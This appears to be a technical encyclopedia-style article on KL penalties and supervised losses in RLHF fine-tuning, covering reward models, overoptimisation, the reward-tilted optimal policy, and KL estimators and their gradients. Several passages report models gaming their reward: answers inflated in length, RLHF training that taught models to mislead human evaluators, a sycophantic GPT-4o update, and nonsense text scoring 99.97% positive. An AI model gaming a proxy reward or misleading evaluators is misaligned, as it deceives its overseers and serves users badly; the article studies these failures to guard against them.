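# Regularisation against a reference policy in language-model fine-tuning: KL penalties, supervised losses and overoptimisation

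## Training a language model on an imperfect reward

Developers often improve a language model by having it produce answers, scoring them automatically and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so enough training on it can yield answers that score well but serve users badly. Regularisation against a reference policy limits this damage by adding to the training objective a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the reference policy, a fixed model that is usually an earlier version of the one being trained.

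The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to imitate example answers, fit a scoring model to human comparisons, and then optimise the language model against that scoring model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used these three stages to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Many later systems follow the same outline.

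### Policies and supervised fine-tuning

A language model takes a text, the prompt x, and produces a response y. It writes the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Researchers call this distribution over responses a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The standard final layer of a language model never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so the ratio of two policies' probabilities for the same response is always defined.

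A pretrained model continues a prompt with the kind of text found on the internet. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to answer the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to make those answers more probable. The loss for a prompt x and example answer y is −log π(y|x), which is 0.69 if the model gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 if it gives a probability of 0.01. One copy of the finished SFT model is then trained further, and a frozen copy serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

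*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the limits of imitation. Good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to capture in a single correct answer. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better.

### From preference pairs to a reward

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking which is better. The preferred response is written y_w (the winner) and the other y_l (the loser). Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The annotator chose the second response. To work faster, InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses at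 a time, which produced 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

To turn choices into numbers, RLHF borrows the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden quality r*(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

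Two responses of equal quality each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every quality leaves these chances unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only differences in quality. Under the model, all annotators also share one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons.

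A reward model r(x, y) estimates this hidden quality. Developers usually build it from a language model, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fit it by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the preference pairs. In the third stage, the policy answers new prompts and the reward model, rather than a person, scores the answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, such as the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) used for InstructGPT, then shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers. For mathematics or code, developers can replace the reward model with a check such as an answer key or a unit test. Such a verifiable reward is less noisy, but Liu and colleagues note that it usually captures a narrow notion of quality.

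### Overoptimisation

Training maximises a score called the proxy reward. This score stands in for the true reward, the actual quality of a response, which nobody can compute for every response. Overoptimisation is a fall in true reward while proxy reward keeps rising. It typically follows a period in which both rise, and researchers have measured this pattern in some detail.

Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, with which it is easily confused. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task, so held-out data exposes the fault. An overoptimised policy has improved at the proxy even on fresh prompts, but a better proxy score no longer means better performance on the goal.

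The usual test for overfitting does not detect the problem in the reward model either. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out labellers, against 72.4% on the labellers whose choices the models had learned from. A gap this small would ordinarily suggest little overfitting, but the test comparisons come from the same source as the training data, in this case mostly responses written by supervised policies, and reinforcement learning then produces a policy that writes differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's responses.

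More data of the same kind will not necessarily close the gap. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons between the SFT policy's responses converges to the best available approximation of human judgement on those responses. They assume that no model in the class being fitted reproduces human judgement exactly, so the best approximation depends on which responses count most. Once the policy has moved, a different reward model would be the best one, and the original does worse than it on the responses the policy now produces. This problem would not arise for a reward model that could represent human judgement exactly and had unlimited data.

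Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy problem in which a response is a point in the plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The reward model ranks points well in the region where the initial policy samples. As the policy moves away from that region, the rankings get worse, and the true reward rises and then falls.

Optimisation also makes matters worse than a random change of distribution would. Liu and colleagues observe that the relevant error is the error on the responses that optimisation selects, not the average over the comparison data. Training selects responses with a high proxy reward, which may be either good or overrated. Errors that cancel out across the dataset therefore do not cancel out in the optimised policy.

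Lambert says that overoptimisation is a problem of measurement, not generalisation, which seems to contradict Ackermann and colleagues. The disagreement is mostly about which model is meant. The policy generalises well at earning the proxy reward, while the reward model fails to generalise to the policy's new responses. In some cases, the proxy is also wrong from the start, on ordinary responses.

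Answer length is the standard example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended questions, using a reward model whose scores correlated strongly with length. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. Simulated annotators (language models standing in for human judges) preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 58% of the time. But they preferred the answers of a policy trained on a reward for length alone 56% of the time, and they may themselves favour long answers. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, however, about half of the gain in reward was independent of length.

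Sounding confident can also raise reward without making an answer more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points across two question-answering set-ups and one programming task, while correctness barely rose. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often after training. If the true reward is correctness, human approval is only a proxy for it, and even a reward model that predicted approval perfectly would have the same flaw.

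Reward models and their errors have changed since these experiments. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as padding, jargon or vagueness, and found that the models' choices contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, several of them near the top of current rankings. An older model still favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against that bias, overcorrected and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. All five scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one, and putting "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers cut accuracy by 22.6% on average.

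Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes such a fault in a released product. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew the update three days later because the model endorsed almost anything that users told it. Training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other rewards. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Expert testers had said that it "felt off", but no evaluation before release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

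### Measuring how far a policy has moved

If a reward model is most reliable near the reference policy, developers need a measure of distance from it. The common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. The divergence is thus the average logarithm of the density ratio over responses that the trained policy itself produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

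Suppose that only two responses exist, a short one and a long one. The reference gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and training moves both to 0.5. Then KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51, using natural logarithms. Exchanging the two policies gives KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. The order matters, then, and it matters much more in extreme cases:

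| Change in the two probabilities | Reference | Trained policy | KL(π‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate shift | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| A nearly unknown response becomes fairly common | 0.999999, 0.000001 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| A common response nearly disappears | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 |

KL(π‖π_ref) is large when the trained policy puts probability where the reference has very little. It stays comparatively small when the policy drops a response that the reference produces. In the last row it can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, even if the second response vanishes. KL(π_ref‖π), by contrast, grows without limit as the probability of a response that the reference produces approaches zero, but increases only slightly when a new response takes a tenth of the probability.

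Researchers call KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse KL and describe it as mode-seeking, since a policy can keep it low while concentrating on a few of the reference's common kinds of output. KL(π_ref‖π) is the forward KL, described as mode-covering. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) derives the gradients of both with respect to the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For the forward KL, the gradient at each outcome is π − π_ref, so training still raises the logit of an outcome the policy has almost stopped producing, in proportion to its reference probability. For the reverse KL, the gradient is π multiplied by the difference between the log density ratio and its average, and the factor of π makes it almost zero for such an outcome.

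Standard RLHF uses the reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the forward and reverse KL on a small model learning mathematics and reports better results with the reverse. It suggests this is because the forward KL kept the model's answers more varied than was useful for the task.

### The two devices

The KL penalty subtracts this divergence from the reward. Training then maximises

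average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets how much reward a unit of divergence must earn to be worth its cost; the policy that maximises this expression has an exact formula. Ackermann and colleagues give the rationale: the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. It does not remove errors inside that region. Singhal and colleagues had a KL penalty in place, with a coefficient of 0.04, when their model's answers more than doubled in length. Raising the coefficient to 0.12 held the average to 120 tokens, but the simulated annotators then preferred the longer answers of the original run by 55% to 45%, and still larger coefficients hampered training.

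The other device is the SFT loss, −log π(y|x) on chosen example responses, which developers add to the objective so that the policy keeps imitating good answers while it optimises the reward. InstructGPT's objective already combined a KL penalty with a similar loss, a weighted term that raised the log-probability of pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added this term because reinforcement learning had worsened the model's results on public language benchmarks. When the examples are sampled from a baseline policy π_base, the average SFT loss equals the forward KL divergence, KL(π_base‖π), plus a constant that does not depend on π. The loss therefore penalises the policy for no longer producing what the baseline produces, but does not separately penalise strange new responses.

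## The KL penalty and the policy it selects

With a KL penalty in place, training looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where E[r(x, y)] is the average proxy reward over the responses that π produces. If π may be any distribution over responses, exactly one policy maximises this expression for each prompt:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference" in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

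### Deriving the optimal policy

The derivation, which appears in the appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), rewrites the objective until only one term depends on π. For a given prompt, the reward and the divergence are both averages over responses from π, so they fit into a single sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm once −β stands in front:

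J(π) = −β · Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This sum would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is not one, because its values do not add up to one. They add up to

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

which is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's responses and goes by the name of partition function. Dividing the denominator by Z(x) turns it into π*, and correcting for that division leaves an extra term:

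J(π) = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference and the reward, but not on π, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from π*. This divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at π = π*.

π* is hard to reach even with the formula, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, too many to score. Developers instead use an algorithm such as PPO to move the policy towards π* step by step. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) measured how close this gets. They trained a small language model to continue passages from books, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. To estimate the reward of π*, they drew many continuations from the reference and weighted each by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, the trained policy still earned clearly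 less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap. A particular run may therefore stop well short of π*. DPO starts from the same formula, solved for the reward.

### What β controls

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and π* approaches the reference. As β shrinks towards zero, even a small lead in score makes exp(r/β) many times larger, and all the probability goes to the top-scoring responses. If several tie, they share it in proportion to their reference probabilities.

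For any β above zero, every response that the reference can produce keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output. The guarantee is weak, because a probability can be above zero and still negligible. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that when a 1.5-billion-parameter model was rewarded for its own certainty, a penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse but did not prevent it.

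Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the optimal policy depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect, because it multiplies each response's weight and Z(x) by the same factor. So it does not matter that human comparisons show only differences in quality, but the size of those differences in the reward model's scores does matter. A value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores on the reference's responses had a variance of 1. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a coefficient of 0.05 worked well with the smaller reward models, but a lower one, 0.0325, worked better with the 70-billion-parameter reward models.

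A single β also has different effects on easy and hard prompts. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is about 7.4 at β = 0.5. A success rate of 50% rises to 88%, while a rate of 1% rises only to 7%. Matrenok and colleagues studied training that rewards at least one success in k attempts. The optimal policy keeps the same form, but each prompt gets its own effective β, and the reward has less influence on prompts that the model already solves. With k = 4, the effective β is 250 times the nominal value on a prompt that the optimal policy solves 90% of the time, and about a third of the nominal value on one that it solves 10% of the time.

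### An example with a mis-scored response

Suppose that only three responses exist. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the proxy reward gives them scores of 0, 1 and 5. The first two scores are correct, but the third should be 0.

At β = 2, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 1.65 and 12.18. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.900, 0.148 and 0.122, which add up to Z = 1.170. Dividing by Z gives the mis-scored response a probability of 0.104. Lowering β to 1 raises its factor from 12.18 to 148.4 and its probability to 0.565. The table shows the optimal policy for several values of β, with KL measured in nats (natural-log units).

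| β | Ordinary response (score 0) | Better response (score 1) | Mis-scored response (score 5) | KL from reference | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.106 | 0.026 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.106 |
| 2 | 0.769 | 0.127 | 0.104 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.342 | 0.093 | 0.565 | 1.95 | 2.92 | 0.093 |
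| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.993 | 4.53 | 4.97 | 0.003 |

As β decreases down the table, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises at first and then drops sharply. This is overoptimisation, and it happens even though the penalty is in place and training finds the exact optimum. At β = 2, the policy is somewhat better than the reference, but at β = 1 the mis-scored response becomes the most common.

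For a given β, the optimal policy depends only on the scores and the reference probabilities. If the third response's score of 5 were accurate, every probability in the table would be the same, and β = 2 would be holding back an excellent answer. The penalty discourages raising the probability of rare responses, whether they are good or bad. A larger β therefore protects against errors in the reward but also suppresses good responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

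A low reference probability also gives only limited protection against a response whose score is too high, because the response's density ratio under π*, exp(r/β)/Z(x), grows exponentially with the score. If all other responses score 0, a response with reference probability p takes more than half of the probability under π* once its score exceeds β · log((1 − p)/p). This threshold is 4.6β for p = 0.01 and 13.8β for p = 0.000001, so making the response ten thousand times rarer only triples the score error needed for it to dominate. A χ² divergence grows with the density ratio rather than its logarithm, so it penalises large ratios more heavily than KL does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, mentions a proposal to use it in place of KL.

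### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the distribution over responses before any evidence. The factor exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and π* is the posterior, the distribution after accounting for that evidence. For instance, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, then exp(r/β) is that probability, and π* is the reference policy's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

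In the three-response example, the prior odds are 90 to 1 in favour of the ordinary response over the mis-scored one. The evidence favours the mis-scored response by 12 to 1 at β = 2, which is too little to overturn the prior, and by 148 to 1 at β = 1, which is enough. On this reading, β expresses how far to trust the reward, and Bayes' rule provides no check on whether the evidence is true.

Korbak and colleagues use this view to explain why reward alone is a poor objective for a language model. Without the penalty, an optimal policy gives all its probability to the top-scoring responses. They stress that this would be a problem even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly, because few people would want a model that always wrote the single best text. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation or summarisation, where a single best output might seem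 enough, because it also shows how uncertain the model is and because the most probable output is often not a good one.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the same cause but proposes a different remedy, which is to divide each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of that outcome. At the optimum, each outcome's probability is then proportional to its reward without any penalty, and a KL term serves only to keep the policy near the reference.

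A rearrangement of the penalty shows how it prevents collapse. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* sets out,

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y|x)],

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The penalty therefore rewards variety and also rewards responses that the reference finds likely. Ziegler and colleagues showed what happens without the reward for likely responses. With no penalty at all, their model answered different prompts with the same string of nonsense, which included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly". With a bonus for entropy alone, the nonsense became more varied. In both cases the sentiment classifier rated the output 99.97% positive. Variety alone did not keep the text readable, so the reference's probabilities must have done that work in the normal runs.

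Korbak and colleagues go further, arguing that staying close to a target distribution, rather than maximising reward, explains RLHF's success. They cite a method that fits a similar target without reinforcement learning and gets comparable results. However, their argument about collapse concerns the optimum, which training may never reach. Lambert shows a run with β = 0 in which a seven-billion-parameter model learned from a verifiable reward over about a million responses. The reward climbed, the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, and Lambert describes the curves as healthy. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on practical choices such as the value of β.

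### A penalty, a limit and a controller

With a penalty, developers choose β, and the divergence follows from that choice. They can instead choose a limit C on the divergence and maximise the average reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ C. The solution has the same form as π*, with β set to the value that makes the divergence equal to C. In the three-response example, a limit of 0.17 selects the same policy as a penalty with β = 2.

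If every score doubles, a fixed KL penalty lets the policy move further from the reference, while a hard limit on the KL leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A hard limit therefore guards against a reward whose scale is wrong. If the scores barely differ, a fixed penalty keeps the policy near the reference, because moving further would add more penalty than reward. Under a hard limit, the optimal policy still moves as far as the limit allows, even if those small differences are noise.

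Ziegler and colleagues combined the two ideas in a controller that adjusts β during training. They had found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. After each step, the controller computes

e = (KL − target) / target, restricted to the range −0.2 to 0.2,

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 15, the raw error is 0.5, the restricted error is 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the divergence is 9, β falls by 1%. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 10 nats for writing cheerful text and 6 for writing vivid descriptions. For summarisation they kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

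Setting a target KL divergence does not establish which divergences are safe. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive penalty but still discarded every run that finished with a divergence above 20 nats, because it associated larger divergences with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

PPO's adaptive penalty, described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is easy to confuse with this one, but it measures the divergence between the policy before and after each update, not the divergence from a fixed reference. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) uses the same kind of rule with a target of 0.02. It doubles β when the divergence reaches 1.5 times the target and halves β when the divergence drops to the target divided by 1.5. Such a rule keeps each update small, but the policy can still move far from its starting point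 over many updates.

According to Lambert, developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, dropped the KL term. The software library TRL no longer includes a version of the Ziegler controller.

### The penalty token by token

Because a response's probability is a product of token probabilities, the logarithm of the density ratio is a sum over tokens:

log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σ log[π(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)],

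where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference gives them 0.25, 0.8 and 0.6. The token terms are 0.69, 0 and 0.41. They add up to 1.10, the logarithm of 3, and the policy is indeed three times as likely as the reference to produce this response. Averaging such sums over the policy's own responses gives the full KL divergence, which implementations estimate from samples.

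In a typical PPO implementation, the reward model scores only the finished response. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes how training adds that score to the reward of the last token, while every token receives −β times its own log ratio. The policy thus gets feedback about divergence at each token, but feedback about quality only at the end. A single token's term is positive when the policy assigns that token a lower probability than the reference does, but the term's expected value over the policy's token distribution is never positive.

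Because the per-token KL terms add up, the same drift per token produces a larger penalty in a longer response. A drift of 0.05 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 100 tokens and 50 nats over 1,000. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses this in a proof about models that learn to reason without answer keys and are rewarded for agreeing with the majority answer. If a model made its answers agree by reducing its reasoning to a fixed pattern, and so departed from the reference at a constant fraction of positions, the KL penalty would grow at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. The proof does not cover a change confined to a few positions.

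How strict a KL target is also depends on the length of the response. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for cheerful continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token. Over a 1,000-token response, the same total would allow only 0.01 nats per token.

### How the penalty entered language-model training

The formula for π* is older than RLHF. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits it to earlier work, including a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks that generate sequences. They took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy.

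Jaques and colleagues trained a network on 30,000 songs, kept a frozen copy as the prior, and rewarded a second copy for following rules of melody. Because they knew the rules were incomplete, they used the KL penalty to preserve what the network had learned from real music. The share of notes in overlong repetitions fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies to the original network's. A network trained on the rules alone ended up producing notes that were about as likely as random ones under the frozen copy.

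Their second task, designing drug-like molecules, exposed a limit of the method. The model learned to exploit the reward with long chains of carbon atoms, so the researchers had to add explicit penalties to the reward. The final model still favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues attribute this partly to the prior, which already made carbon very likely, and a KL penalty does little to discourage faults that the reference policy shares.

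Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to GPT-2, a pretrained language model, with a reward learned from human comparisons. They wanted it to keep the output varied and to keep the policy where the reward model was valid. The penalty was also part of the task, since labellers judged only the style of a text and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic. A bug showed that the penalty has little to do with whether the content is good. It reversed the sign of the reward but left the model regularised towards natural language. Because labellers were told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

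In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave two of the same reasons for the penalty, that it encourages variety and keeps outputs near those the reward model had seen, but they no longer described it as part of the task. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token and gave only one reason, to reduce overoptimisation of the reward model. Lambert reports in *Regularization* that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026.

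## Estimating the penalty from samples

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training software estimates the KL divergence from the log ratios of sampled tokens. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) gives three formulas for this estimate, which are still called k1, k2 and k3. All three are sensible estimates of how far the policy has moved, but they behave quite differently as penalties, and one way of using k1 does not pull the policy towards the reference at all.

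### Three estimates of the same number

Write ρ for the density ratio π/π_ref of a sampled response or token. Then

k1 = log ρ

k2 = ½ · (log ρ)²

k3 = log ρ + 1/ρ − 1

k1 comes straight from the definition of KL, so its average over the policy's own samples is exactly right. Individual values are noisy, however, and they are negative whenever the policy has made a token less likely, although the divergence itself never is. k2 is never negative and varies less, but it is biased: its average differs from the KL divergence, though only slightly when the two policies are close.

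k3 adds 1/ρ − 1 to k1. Over samples from π, the average of 1/ρ is Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so the added term averages zero and k3 remains unbiased. The term is large when log ρ is low, which usually cancels much of the noise, and k3 is never negative.

Suppose the two responses in the earlier KL example are single tokens, A and B. Their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 under the reference and 0.5 each under the policy, so the true divergence is still 0.51.

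| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the policy samples A (ρ = 0.56) | −0.59 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Value if the policy samples B (ρ = 5) | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Standard deviation | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions with equal variance. At a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.4 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was 0.2%. At a true divergence of 0.5, the bias of k2 rose to 25%, and k3 was only slightly less noisy than k1. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2.

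k3 loses its advantage when the policy becomes much narrower than the reference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, drew 10,000 samples from a bell curve a fifth as wide as the reference curve, with a true divergence of 1.13. In four runs, k1 averaged 1.13 every time, while k3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98, with a standard deviation that ranged from 1.5 to 27. The variance of k3 is infinite in this case. A language model's vocabulary is finite, so the variance is finite too, but it can still be very large, because 1/ρ is huge for any token that the policy has nearly abandoned.

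### Why a good estimate can give the wrong gradient

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the divergence. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that an unbiased estimate of the value need not have an unbiased gradient. The parameters affect the average of k in two ways: they change the value of k for each response, and they change how often the policy produces that response. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, the product rule gives

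∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π(y|x)].

Developers can add k to the loss and differentiate it. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it computes only E[∇k]. Alternatively, they can subtract β · k from the reward as a detached number, which the software treats as a constant. The reinforcement-learning algorithm multiplies each reward by ∇log π, so this gives only E[k · ∇log π]. Each method therefore computes one of the gradient's two terms, and whether that term is enough depends on the estimator.

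Because the reference is fixed, ∇k1 is ∇log π. Its average is zero, because Σ π · ∇log π = Σ ∇π and probabilities sum to one. As a loss, k1 therefore adds noise and no penalty. In the reward, it gives E[log ρ · ∇log π], which is the whole gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), since the only other term, E[∇log π], is zero.

Differentiating k2 gives log ρ · ∇log π, the same expression. k2 therefore has exactly the right gradient when used as a loss, even though its value is biased. It does not give the right gradient when used in the reward, because squaring discards the sign of log ρ and so penalises tokens that have become too rare as well as those that have become too common.

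Differentiating k3 gives (1 − 1/ρ) · ∇log π. Over samples from π, the first term averages to zero and the second averages to −Σ π_ref · ∇log π, which is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). If k3 is instead used in the reward, the expected gradient is the true gradient minus the forward KL gradient.

In the two-token example, let one logit control the probability of B. The true gradient with respect to that logit is 0.549, and the six combinations give the following averages:

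| Estimator | In the reward | As a loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.549 (true gradient) | 0 (no penalty) |
| k2 | 0.281 (not the gradient of either KL) | 0.549 (true gradient) |
| k3 | 0.149 (true minus forward) | 0.400 (gradient of the forward KL) |

Putting k3 in the reward can push the policy further from the reference. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5. If the policy samples that token, k1 is −6.2, which acts as a bonus and helps raise the token's probability again, but k3 is 493, a penalty that lowers it further.

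As a loss, k3 does pull the policy towards the reference, and Liu and colleagues describe it as a first-order approximation to the correct penalty. Its coefficient, 1 − 1/ρ, is close to the correct one, log ρ, when ρ is near 1. At ρ = 1.1 the two are 0.091 and 0.095, but at ρ = 100 they are 0.99 and 4.6, and at ρ = 0.01 they are −99 and −4.6. This is awkward for a guard against overoptimisation, because the pull is too weak on responses that training has made much more likely, where a mis-scored response would be, and much too strong on those that the policy has nearly dropped.

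### GRPO and the effect of later tokens

k3 as a loss is the usual choice in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, explains that putting the KL term in the loss avoids complicating the calculation of those relative scores. According to *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, nearly every GRPO implementation still does this.

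Applying the loss token by token introduces another error, because differentiating each token's own term ignores that token's effect on later terms. An early token can lead to a passage that the reference would rarely produce, even if the policy and the reference assign that token the same probability. Tang and Munos show that the full gradient multiplies ∇log π(y_t|x, y_<t) by the sum of the log ratios from position t to the end of the response. Putting k1 in the reward supplies that sum if the algorithm credits each token with its own penalty and all later ones.

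This qualifies a central result of Liu and colleagues, that k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss are interchangeable. Their proof treats the whole response as a single choice. If k2 is a separate loss on each token, as is common, it gives only part of the gradient. Applying k3 to whole responses is also problematic, because 1/ρ then contains the exponential of a sum over all the tokens. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that k2 allowed stable learning on Sudoku puzzles where this exponential made k3 unsuitable.

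### Experiments

Tang and Munos first used a toy problem with 100 possible responses, in which they could calculate the optimal policy. Training with the correct gradient approached that policy and came closer with more samples per update. Training with k3 as a loss converged to the optimum for the forward KL instead.

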